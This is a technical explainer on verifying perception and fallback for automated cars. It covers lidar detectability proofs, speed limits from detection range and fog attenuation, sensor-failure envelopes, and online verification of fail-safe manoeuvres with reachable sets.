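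eₖ₊₁ = (A − LC) eₖ − L vₖ + wₖ

The researchers look for a matrix L that keeps e inside a fixed set for every permitted v and w. The planner can then leave a margin the size of that set around every limit. They tested the approach in simulation and on a small wheeled robot.

The bound on v is an assumption in this work, and it applies only near states where the network had plenty of training data. The controller has to keep the vehicle in that region, and it can do so only while the bound holds. The argument isn't circular if the vehicle starts inside the region and each step provably leads to another state inside it. But one large error could push the vehicle out of the region, where the bound may no longer apply.

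The example car's estimator intersects the network's interval with the prediction, as it does for the lidar. The calculation is the same whether the 1.8 m bound comes from a proof or from 999 calibration errors, but the guarantee is different.

Geng and colleagues prove that if all the errors in a run stay within their bounds with a probability of at least 1 − α, then sets computed by worst-case methods from those bounds contain the true state throughout the run with at least the same probability. This is because a worst-case set can exclude the true state only after some error has exceeded its bound. Applying worst-case methods to statistical bounds therefore adds no further risk, but it can't turn a statistical bound into a hard one, even if the lidar, the radar and the motion model all have hard bounds.

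| Basis of the network's bound | What holds for the estimator's sets |
|---|---|
| Proof for every state and image in the envelope | They contain the true state whenever the other assumptions hold |
| Conformal prediction on whole runs | They contain the true state throughout at least 1 − α of runs like those in calibration |
| Conformal prediction on single frames | The chance of losing the true state within N frames is at most Nα |

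The last row, like the lidar's statistical bound, is of little use for driving because Nα reaches 100% within ten seconds at a miss rate of 1%. A sampled perception contract has the same weakness if its conformance rate applies to single outputs.

The guarantee for whole runs also depends on the controller. Geng and colleagues collect their calibration runs with the same controller they later verify, because the controller influences which states the vehicle visits and therefore which errors occur. If a carmaker updates the planner to brake later, more of the car's camera images will show vehicles up close, and the old calibration runs may no longer represent its driving. The carmaker would have to recalibrate even though the camera and the network are unchanged.

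A designer can keep a hard guarantee by counting the network's misses toward the fault limit. Suppose the example car uses lidar, radar and the network, with a fault limit of one. The set then contains the true gap however wrong the network is, as long as the lidar and radar stay within their bounds. But the network can never make the set narrower than the lidar and radar would alone. The network becomes useful when the lidar or radar fails, but from then on the guarantee depends on the network again. With a miss rate of 1% per frame, the set could stop containing the true gap about ten seconds after the first fault.

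## Setting speed from what the sensors can detect

Enclosures and error bounds cover only objects that perception has detected. If perception misses the stopped vehicle, the software has no gap to compute, and the planner treats the road ahead as empty.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes that involved automated driving and had published investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored the person's presence.

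To close this gap, the car needs a guarantee that it will detect every obstacle of at least a stated height within a stated distance. Bansal and colleagues call the proven condition that supports this guarantee a detectability model. The speed limit then depends on that distance and how quickly the car can stop.

### Which obstacles a lidar always detects

Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, an existing geometric lidar algorithm that involves no training. Their proof covers its main step, which separates obstacles from the road surface.

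A rotating lidar has a column of lasers at fixed angles. The study takes its figures from the Waymo Open Dataset, recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. That lidar has 64 lasers and sits 2.184 m above the ground, and its lowest beam reaches the road about 6.7 m away. At a distance D, a beam that points down at an angle ξ from a lidar at height h has a height of

H(D) = h − D tan ξ

The algorithm works up each column from the lowest beam. For each return, it computes the slope of the line to it from the return below. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on a vertical surface. When the slope changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in the tests), the algorithm classifies that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

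For flat ground, an upright obstacle and error-free distances, the theorem says that the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of two conditions holds:

- At least two beams hit the obstacle.
- One beam hits it, and the line to that point from the last return on the road is steeper than the threshold.

Two beams are enough because the slope rises from 0 degrees on the road to 90 degrees on the obstacle in two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold.

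Suppose neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart. At 50 m they are about 17 cm apart in height, so at least two of them hit any obstacle 35 cm tall, but only one may hit a 20 cm obstacle. If that beam hits 15 cm up, the last return from the road is 0.6 m in front of the obstacle. The line between the two returns rises at 15 degrees, and the algorithm detects the obstacle. If the beam hits only 5 cm up, the last road return is 2.7 m in front, the line rises at 1 degree, and the algorithm mistakes the obstacle for road.

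The minimum detectable height therefore jumps up and down with distance. The researchers draw a straight line above all the peaks, which gives a rule of the form "height at least a × distance + b". For Waymo's lidar, the minimum itself stayed below 0.5 m at all distances up to 75 m. The researchers also extend the model to leaning surfaces, obstacles that start above the ground, changes in the road's slope and bounded distance errors.

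The model has three constraints:

- **Returning beams.** Every beam that hits a solid surface within range must come back strongly enough to register. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- **Width.** The obstacle must be wide enough that beams can't pass on both sides of it. Waymo's columns are 0.136 degrees apart, or about 18 cm at 75 m.
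- **Ground first.** At least one beam must hit the road before the obstacle. This excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, which other sensors mounted lower on the car have to cover.

The first constraint is the hardest to justify because the proof has to assume that echoes from an obstacle reach the sensor. It shows only that the software recognises the obstacle once they arrive.

### The test on Waymo's recordings

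The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from Waymo's validation set. The labels marked 98,224 obstacles, counted frame by frame. Removing those too close for the model left 93,030, of which 7,565 could have collided with the car within the time it needed to stop.

An automatic check accepted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no missed obstacles. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place. The other ten all involved one vehicle, which the algorithm had detected but split in two.

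This is a good result, but the count of zero misses depends on how the researchers themselves judged 2.2% of the cases after seeing them. Frames from the same scene are also closely related. If we count scenes instead of frames, up to 17% of clear-weather scenes could still contain a miss, at 95% confidence.

The check also accepted detections that overestimated the distance by up to 10 cm plus 5% of that distance. At 40 m that is 2.1 m, ten times the example lidar's error bound. A planner that relies on these detections has to subtract this error from the available stopping distance.

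### A simple checker beside the neural network

The group then built the algorithm into a driving system, described in *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The system borrows from the Simplex architecture, an older design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. Apollo, the driving software that Antonante and colleagues also used, drives the car using its neural detectors, and Depth Clustering runs beside it as a safety layer. The safety layer brakes if it detects an obstacle that Apollo has missed and that the car could hit within its stopping time.

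The safety layer can be simple because it needs only the distance to an obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It doesn't need to classify the obstacle, so an unstable classification, as in the pedestrian crash, would not affect it. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, but underestimating it only makes the ride somewhat less comfortable.

The safety layer is deliberately limited, so its guarantee covers obstacles that Apollo misses but not Apollo's bad decisions about obstacles it has detected. If a deer jumps in front of the car and Apollo misses it, the safety layer brakes, which at least reduces the impact speed and gives Apollo more time. If Apollo then detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. It does this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and the safety layer can't determine which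 is better.

### From detection distance to speed

A car at speed v covers vt during its reaction time t and another v²/2a while braking at a constant rate a. To stop within the detection distance R, it needs

vt + v²/2a ≤ R

Solving for the highest speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

The theorem in *Perception Simplex* states that below this speed, the car avoids every stationary obstacle of the required height that the neural detectors miss, if the model's constraints hold. R is the lidar's range in the current weather or the model's guaranteed detection distance, whichever is smaller, minus a safety margin.

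Suppose the example car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² in an emergency, slightly harder than the 5 m/s² assumed earlier. A detection range of 75 m allows 27.1 m/s (98 km/h), and 7.5 m allows 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). A tenth of the range still allows about a quarter of the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At its usual 15 m/s, the car needs to detect obstacles from at least 26.3 m away.

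Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for their simulations, assuming a reaction time of 0.01 s, braking at 7.5 m/s², a margin of 0.1 m and an obstacle 0.75 m tall. The stopping distance at that speed is 21 m, much shorter than the simulated lidar's range of 100 m. The lidar's 32 beams are spread over 41 degrees, so at 21 m they are on average half a metre apart. A lidar's rated range can therefore be several times the distance at which it is certain to detect a particular obstacle.

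The simulated car started 10 to 100 m from a stationary vehicle at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. The researchers compared three set-ups over 2,400 runs. In the first, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which is the best it could do. In the third, the researchers made the neural detectors miss the vehicle, so the safety layer had to respond. Below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer matched the outcomes of full braking. Above that speed, it had more collisions than full braking did.

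Only three of the starting speeds (5, 10 and 15 m/s) were below the limit, and every run used the same scenario. A car that matches full braking can still collide, because no software can stop a car in time if it starts at 15 m/s only 10 m from an obstacle.

The assumed reaction time is also too short. In the paper's own measurements, obstacle detection takes up to 38 ms and the checks that follow take up to 10 ms. A lidar that scans ten times a second can add another 100 ms before it detects the obstacle. With these delays the limit falls to 16.7 m/s, and with a reaction time of 0.5 s it falls to 14.4 m/s. The 0.1 m margin is small compared with the distance error allowed in the Waymo test, about 1.2 m at this range.

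### How far lidar reaches in fog

Fog reduces R, and *Perception Simplex* offers a rule of thumb for how much. It assumes that a lidar's range shrinks in proportion to the attenuation coefficient, σ, which describes how quickly air weakens light:

range in fog = range in clear air × σ(clear) / σ(fog)

The paper uses coefficients of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, so fog cuts the range to a hundredth of its clear-air value. In fog, a 75 m lidar would reach 0.75 m, and the example car could travel at 1.2 m/s, a slow walking pace.

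The coefficients come from *Comparison of laser beam propagation at 785 nm and 1550 nm*, a paper by Kim, McArthur and Korevaar on laser communication between buildings. The paper gives the value for clear air as 0.1, or 0.43 decibels per kilometre, so the coefficients are per kilometre. Over 75 m and back, clear air therefore removes only 1.5% of the light. Under the rule, this is the most loss the lidar can tolerate.

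What mainly limits a lidar in clear air is that the reflected light spreads out, so an echo from twice as far away is a quarter as strong. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give an equation that includes both effects. For a given target, the strength of the echo is proportional to

e^(−2σR) / R²

The factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. If the lidar can just detect an object at 75 m in clear air, its range in fog is the distance at which the echo is equally weak. With σ at 0.01 per metre (10 per kilometre), that distance is about 47 m, which allows a speed of 21 m/s.

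A coefficient of 10 per kilometre doesn't describe dense fog, either. It corresponds to a visibility of about 300 m, where visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing perception, uses this definition and has coefficients for three thicker fogs. The table compares the proportional rule with the lidar equation.

| Visibility | σ per metre | Range by the proportional rule | Range by the lidar equation | Speed limit with the equation |
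|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.0001 | 75 m | 75 m | 27 m/s |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 0.75 m | 47 m | 21 m/s |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 0.42 m | 38 m | 19 m/s |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 0.25 m | 30 m | 16 m/s |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.13 m | 21 m | 13 m/s |

The rule is conservative about attenuation. At the distance it gives, fog removes as much light as clear air does at full range, and the echo is much stronger because the object is so close. But an envelope built on this rule would keep the car almost stationary in fog that barely impairs a lidar at town speeds.

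### What fog chambers show

In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) tested four car lidars in a fog chamber in France. When visibility was below 40 m, the lidars' maximum range was well under 25 m, even for a board that reflected 90% of the light. Two of the models have a manufacturer's rated range of 120 m for a bright target in clear air. From that figure, the lidar equation predicts a range of about 22 m at 40 m visibility, while the proportional rule predicts 16 cm.

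The equation is less accurate for dark objects. Li and colleagues used the same chamber to measure how much visibility a lidar needs in fog to report the correct distance to a target. For a point on a board 15 m away that reflected 5% of the light, visibility had to reach 77 m. The lidar's rated range is 200 m for a target that reflects 80%, which scales to about 50 m for this board. At 77 m visibility, the equation then predicts a range of about 22 m, almost 50% more than the 15 m the lidar achieved.

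Part of the difference probably arises because a wet surface reflects less than a dry one, and because the echo from nearby fog can be stronger than the echo from the target. Until the fog had cleared enough, the lidar measured distances much shorter than the true 15 m.

The range also depends heavily on the object. With visibility at 15 m, the lidar still fully detected two reflective traffic signs 15 m away. On a car, it detected the number plate first and the tyres and windows last. The legs of a dummy pedestrian were about as dark as the 5% board. A speed limit for fog therefore has to be based on the range for the darkest obstacle the car must avoid, preferably a measured range.

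In clear weather, too, a range figure like 75 m means little in an envelope unless it comes with the target's reflectivity. Two of the lidars that Bijelic and colleagues tested have a rated range of 120 m for a target that reflects 80% of the light, but only 50 m for one that reflects 10%. With the example car's brakes, these ranges allow speeds of 35 and 21.7 m/s, respectively. Manufacturers also measure and evaluate nominal range in different ways, according to *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025).

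Changing the laser's wavelength doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues found that fog weakens light at 785 and 1,550 nanometres equally when visibility is below 500 m.

### Measuring the range on the road

Recent measurements suggest that it is difficult to define an envelope by stating a minimum visibility and relying on weather data. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test site run by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office. For two years, lidars, radars and cameras recorded fixed targets up to 250 m away, while several weather instruments measured conditions across the site. Visibility fell below 1,000 m for a total of 206 hours.

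The researchers found that sensors often performed worse in heavier rain or fog. But the uncertainties were large, and wet sensor windows and wet targets also affected performance. They concluded that it is problematic to name a rain rate or visibility at which a sensor becomes unreliable.

The car could instead estimate its lidar's range as it drives. Lee (2026) proposed a way to do this in *Reading the Fog*. Most software discards echoes from fog as noise, but Lee's method calculates σ from how quickly the echoes from 0.5 to 3 m away weaken with distance. It then estimates the detection range as 3.912/σ. In two recordings of heavy fog, the estimate was between 17 and 19 m. Over six test runs, a regression based on the fog echoes predicted the distance at which the lidar first detected an object, with an average error of 1.99 m.

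Lee suggests using the estimate to cap a car's speed. With an estimate of 18 m, the example car could travel at 12 m/s. However, the constant 3.912 corresponds to a contrast of 2%, not the 5% given in the paper. With 5%, the constant would be 3.0, which would lower the estimate to about 14 m and the speed cap to 10.3 m/s.

A guarantee would also need a limit on the largest error, which an average doesn't provide. The formula gives the same range for a traffic sign and a pedestrian in dark trousers. Fog within 3 m of the car may also be thinner than fog 20 m ahead. Finally, a neural network decides which echoes come from fog, so the speed cap would again depend on an unverified component.

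### Moving and hidden obstacles

The speed theorem covers stationary obstacles and those moving away. From 15 m/s, the example car takes 3 s to stop and covers 26.3 m. An oncoming car that keeps driving at 15 m/s covers another 45 m in that time, so the example car has to detect it from 71 m away. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 4.5 m in those 3 s, more than the width of a lane, so the car also has to detect pedestrians on the pavement.

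To decide whether to brake, the safety layer works out everywhere an obstacle could reach before the car stops, given the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration. If it can't measure the obstacle's speed reliably, it has to assume a high one, and the car then brakes for many obstacles that pose no threat.

Frequency-modulated lidar, a newer kind, could help because it measures how fast each point moves towards or away from the sensor, as radar does. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with such sensors, also describes them as more robust in fog and direct sunlight. But they don't directly measure sideways movement, which matters most when a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

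Hidden obstacles need a separate rule because they can move into the car's path, as when a child runs out from behind a parked van. Bansal and colleagues argue that the car doesn't need to detect an obstacle completely hidden behind one it has already detected, because avoiding the first also avoids the second. That works for vehicles behind a wall, but not for the child. If the van is 10 m ahead, the example car can stop before reaching it only if it is travelling at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) or less.

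Glass, very dark surfaces and spray from a lorry can all leave the lidar without a usable echo, even in otherwise clear air. One remedy would be to count a stretch of road as free only if beams come back from the road surface. The distance to the farthest reliable road return would then limit the car's speed, and fog would lower the limit by shortening that distance. But wet tarmac reflects little light back to the sensor, so the car would often slow down on an empty road.

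### The cost of braking for nothing

The Waymo test counted missed obstacles but not false ones. A detector that reported obstacles everywhere would never miss one, but the car couldn't drive. The detectability model also leaves out the later steps of Depth Clustering that remove false detections, so the theorem no longer describes what the car does if one of those steps removes a real obstacle.

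Evidence on false braking is limited. In one simulation, the car started 50 m behind a vehicle in the next lane. It braked slightly more often with the safety layer than with Apollo alone, with little effect on speed. On real roads, even one false obstacle in every 100,000 frames would make a car processing ten frames a second brake unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours.

Requiring the obstacle to appear in two successive frames would remove many of these errors, but it would add 0.1 s to the reaction time, which lowers the example car's limit at 75 m from 27.1 to 26.6 m/s. That seems a good trade, though the requirement doesn't help with false echoes that persist.

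Fog produces such echoes. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* ranks false points as the most severe effect of bad weather on lidar, ahead of reduced range. These points can appear well before the fog is thick. In outdoor tests reported in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, one lidar began showing points in empty air when visibility fell below 2,500 m and another below 800 m, while a third showed almost none.

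The safety layer would brake for false lidar points caused by fog unless a filter removed them first, and the filter would need its own proof that it never removes points from a real obstacle. Without that proof, the envelope has to exclude fog in which the lidar reports false points, even if the lidar could still detect obstacles far enough away for the car to stop.

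## Planning fallback after a sensor is lost

If the example car's lidar stops sending data, the radar and the camera still measure the gap ahead. The car has left the envelope that requires all three sensors, but it may still be inside a smaller one that requires only two. Designers can work out these smaller envelopes in advance and store them in a table, with one row for each set of working sensors.

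### Building the table

Suppose tests show that, within 75 m, the lidar detects every obstacle the car must avoid, and that the camera does so within 20 m in clear daylight. The radar can miss pedestrians, so the designer doesn't count on it for detection. Only the camera can read traffic lights. Fog can make the lidar and the camera wrong at the same time, and only the radar would reveal the error. With all three sensors, the car has a fault limit of one and may drive at 15 m/s.

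| Working sensors | Widest set for a gap of 40 m | Permitted speed and places | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, radar, camera | 3.0 m | 15 m/s, whole ODD | None needed |
| Lidar, radar | 0.4 m | 15 m/s, no traffic lights | Finish the trip, then go for repair |
| Lidar, camera | 0.4 m | 15 m/s, clear air | Finish the trip, then go for repair |
| Radar, camera | 1.0 m | 12 m/s, clear daylight | Drive to the nearest parking place |
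| Any one sensor | 0.4 to 3.0 m | None | Stop at the roadside |
| None | Grows by 0.4 m a second | None | Carry out the stored stop |

The 12 m/s limit comes from the camera's 20 m range. At that speed the car needs 18 m to react and stop, which leaves 2 m for errors in the measured distance. With a single sensor, the car has nothing to check that sensor's readings against, so it should not continue the trip.

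The set in the first row is wide because the software has to allow for one unknown fault. Once it knows which sensor has failed, it no longer has to do this, so the set can be narrower. But the car has then reached its fault limit, so a planner that chose the car's speed from the width of the set alone might increase it just as the guarantee became weaker.

Without a table that gives an operating envelope for each sensor failure, the car has only one envelope and must stop at the first fault. With the table, it can keep driving, avoiding some junctions if a camera fails and slowing down if a lidar fails.

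The software may be unable to determine which row applies. If the lidar and radar disagree and nothing shows which is wrong, the car has to follow the stricter of the two possible rows for each limit. In clear daylight, the speed limit is then 12 m/s.

The number of possible rows doubles with each added sensor, so twenty sensors give more than a million. Designers can merge rows that have the same limits, and make the car stop for any combination they haven't analysed.

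### Holding a safe manoeuvre before the fault

If the lidar fails when the example car is travelling at 15 m/s, the car is already above the 12 m/s limit in the radar-and-camera row. Braking to 12 m/s at 3 m/s² takes one second, during which the car's stopping distance is longer than the camera's range. The car is safe only if the lidar's last scan showed enough free road to stop and the car had already planned a stop that also avoids moving traffic.

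A car that started planning after the fault would have less information and less time, and might have no safe manoeuvre left. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff therefore have the planner always maintain an emergency manoeuvre that can stop the vehicle without a collision.

### How long the car can wait

Suppose the example car loses its position measurements on a straight road and can't see the lane markings. It is in the middle of its lane, with 0.85 m on each side, as in the earlier example. Its position was uncertain by 0.05 m when the measurements stopped, which leaves a margin of 0.8 m. The inertial sensors still give its heading to within 0.5 degrees, so at 15 m/s its sideways uncertainty grows by 15 × sin 0.5°, or 0.13 m, every second.

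Braking at 3 m/s² takes 37.5 m, over which the same heading error adds 0.33 m. That leaves 0.47 m for the time before braking, so the car must start to brake within about 3.6 s. In general, for a margin M, a speed v, a braking rate a and a heading error θ in radians, the longest wait is

t = M/(vθ) − v/(2a)

| Speed | Longest wait, braking at 3 m/s² | Longest wait, braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
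| 10 m/s | 7.5 s | 8.3 s |
| 15 m/s | 3.6 s | 4.9 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.3 s | 2.9 s |
| 25 m/s | None | 1.6 s |

At 25 m/s, the car drifts more than 0.8 m sideways during gentle braking alone, so it could leave its lane even if it braked at once. The heading error therefore limits the speed, just as the detection distance does.

The 3.6 s has to cover everything that happens before the car slows down. If choosing the fallback and applying the brakes take 0.5 s, the software has 3.1 s to detect the fault. It can easily detect a silent receiver in that time, but it may miss a slow drift for many minutes while the growing error uses up the same margin. If the position can drift by 0.3 m before an alarm is certain, only 0.5 m of the margin remains, and the car must start braking within 1.3 s of the alarm.

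The heading estimate may also get worse during the manoeuvre. If a gyroscope error adds 0.05 degrees of uncertainty every second, the original 3.6 s shrinks to 2.3 s. On a bend, the car would also need to know how far along the road it is to steer in the right place.

### Checking each plan with reachable sets

A stop also has to avoid other traffic. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) compare the set of positions the car could occupy at each moment with the set that other road users could occupy. The car's set allows for sensor noise, disturbances and an uncertain starting state. If the two sets never overlap, no collision is possible under the stated assumptions. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

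These reachable sets grow quickly. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² will have moved between 7.5 and 12.5 m after one second, and between 10 and 30 m after two. In dense traffic, a ten-second plan will almost certainly intersect one of these sets, even if nothing dangerous is likely to happen.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, avoid this problem by verifying only the first part of the plan, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. The software repeats four steps:

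1. It predicts every position that other road users could legally reach.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's intended path and adds a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop on the shoulder.
3. It computes every position the car could occupy along this combined path, and checks for overlaps with the predicted positions of others.
4. If there are none, the car may follow the new path. Otherwise, it continues with the last path that passed, including the manoeuvre at its end.

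The proof works by induction. The car starts at a standstill, with staying put as its safe manoeuvre. In every later cycle, it either gets a new verified manoeuvre or keeps the old one. The planner that proposes the paths needs no proof of its own, so it can be a neural network. The car stores the latest manoeuvre in redundant memory, so it can still carry out that manoeuvre if the computer fails to produce a new one. The calculations took 16 ms in one highway scenario and 14 ms in one urban scenario.

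Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, require the manoeuvre to end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. Behind another vehicle, the car can satisfy this by keeping a distance of at least

v²/(2a) + vδ − v₂²/(2a₂)

Here v, a and δ are the car's speed, braking rate and reaction time, and v₂ and a₂ are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. If both travel at 15 m/s, the example car brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s, and the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the required distance is 12.2 m.

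A gentle manoeuvre is more comfortable but lasts longer, so the software must predict further ahead and rejects more plans. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise.

### Road tests

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they gave it a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam vehicle in its lane. After 7 s, the safety software took over and stopped the car just in front of the foam vehicle.

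In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the car changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers simulated. Verification took 13 to 26 ms in these three experiments.

To find out how often the software would intervene in real traffic, the researchers recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17 km route between two BMW sites in and near Munich, and checked the driver's choices afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, the software failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64%.

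| Reason | Cases | Intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Numerical solver failed | 14 | No |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

A drive took about 23 minutes, so 101 cases would be more than four a minute. Many of these cases probably belonged to the same events, because the software checked the situation about every quarter of a second. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%.

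The 18 cases of high uncertainty are the most relevant to sensor faults. Losing a sensor usually increases uncertainty about the surroundings, so a car that keeps the same speed would probably reject more plans and brake more often.

These short computing times depend on simplified models of the car. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) reports a more general method, which took 64 s to prove one planned path safe among six other vehicles, accounting for disturbances and measurement errors. That is fast enough to check a design but far too slow to use while driving.

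The scenarios Pek and Althoff describe don't include the loss of a sensor, which could cause two further problems for the stored manoeuvre. The software verified it with sets from before the fault, which may already have been wrong if a sensor had been drifting unnoticed. The car must also be able to carry out the manoeuvre without the lost sensor. Swerving onto a shoulder requires an accurate position, and a car that has just lost its position measurements may only be able to brake in its lane. A designer can address this by verifying a manoeuvre in every cycle for each sensor that could fail, using the uncertainty that would remain without that sensor.

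### What the proof assumes about other road users

Online verification relies on assumptions about traffic as well as sensors. Pek, Koschi and Althoff list four for vehicles: their acceleration is limited, they don't reverse in a lane, they don't accelerate beyond a set speed, and they only move into lanes with the same direction of travel. If a vehicle violates one of these assumptions, the software drops that assumption for that vehicle, but only after the violation, when there may no longer be a safe manoeuvre.

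Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view, so the proof doesn't cover missed obstacles. In their experiments, they limited pedestrian speed to 2 m/s, which a running child easily exceeds.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls the resulting guarantee legal safety. The car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules, but someone who breaks them can still hit it. In recorded urban scenarios, the car executed only safe paths even when its planner did not account for other traffic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker of University College London said the method ensures collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

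### Checking the switches between modes

A verified stop works only if the computer that starts it is still working. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that keeps working after several faults, including faults in its own monitors. A nominal channel runs the full driving software. A simpler safety channel has its own sensors, controller and network. As a last resort, the main controller can brake without using any sensors.

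| Mode | What has failed | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | Drives normally |
| Detour | Part of the safety channel | Drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort Stop | Part of the nominal channel, or the vehicle has left its ODD | Pulls over gently, using the safety channel |
| Safe Stop | The main controller or main network | Pulls over quickly or stops in its lane, using the safety channel |
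| Emergency Stop | Parts of both channels | Brakes as hard as possible without sensors |

In one of their examples, three faults occur in a row. A sensor fails, and the program monitoring it fails before reporting the problem. The main controller detects the monitor's failure and shuts down the affected software, and the safety channel begins a Comfort Stop. The safety controller then fails too, so the main controller switches to an Emergency Stop.

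The researchers described the whole system in mCRL2, a language for modelling programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Its tools can explore every state the model can reach. They proved five properties:

- The system never deadlocks, meaning that it never reaches a state in which nothing more can happen.
- Exactly one working component controls the vehicle at all times.
- Nominal mode always gives way to Detour, Comfort Stop or Safe Stop when necessary.
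- Detour always gives way to Emergency Stop when necessary.
- Comfort Stop always gives way to Safe Stop or Emergency Stop when necessary.

An early version of the model deadlocked. Messages about a faulty safety sensor had filled the main network, so the main controller couldn't send the command to start a Detour. The tools took more than ten days to find the deadlock, which appeared only when the network could hold three messages. The same model had passed every check with room for one or two. After a correction, the final model passed with room for three. It had over a billion states, and the proof took several days.

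The result doesn't automatically extend to a network that holds four messages, and the model leaves out much of what makes fallback difficult. In the model, every fault is permanent, and the system always detects it. The power supply and the safety channel's network never fail. Switching between modes takes no time, and only certain combinations of faults can occur.

The model also treats the vehicle as safe the moment a Safe Stop or Emergency Stop begins. The example car would still travel 18.75 m while braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s, unable to detect anything in front of it. The proof therefore covers only the switching logic, so the time budget and the reachable sets have to cover the stopping manoeuvre.

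### Stopping in a live lane

A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Pek and Althoff leave following vehicles in the car's own lane out of the calculation, because traffic law requires them to keep a safe distance. An inattentive lorry driver who hit the stopped car would be to blame, but the law wouldn't protect the passengers from the collision.

Braking gently gives the traffic behind more time to respond. Suppose a driver follows the example car at 15 m/s, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the example car also brakes at 6 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 22.5 m to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 m is enough. But gentle braking also shortens the time budget from 4.9 to 3.6 s, so a designer has to weigh the risk of a collision from behind against the risk of drifting out of the lane.

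It is better not to stop in the lane, so Fu and colleagues try a gentle pull-over first and keep separate sensors for it. The table of working sensors can help keep a car with a failed sensor off roads without a shoulder. Pulling over only works if enough sensors survive to guide the car to the side.

Moving again after a stop can be worse than staying put. A paper by the California State Assembly describes a crash on 2 October 2023 in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 m). A fallback that always tries to leave the lane therefore needs to check for someone underneath or beside the car. But earlier that year, other Cruise cars had frozen at junctions and blocked emergency responders.

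### What robotaxi operators do

Waymo told Californian regulators in January 2026 (*Advice Letter 0004*) that its ODD covers all road types, speed limits, rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The cars tend to slow down as fog or rain gets heavier. Waymo can also restrict some or all of its cars by time of day, road feature or weather.

If a car meets conditions outside these limits, its software should be able to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state. The ODD statement has no entry for failed sensors. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved the accompanying safety plan on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

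A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a fallback can fail across a fleet. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late.

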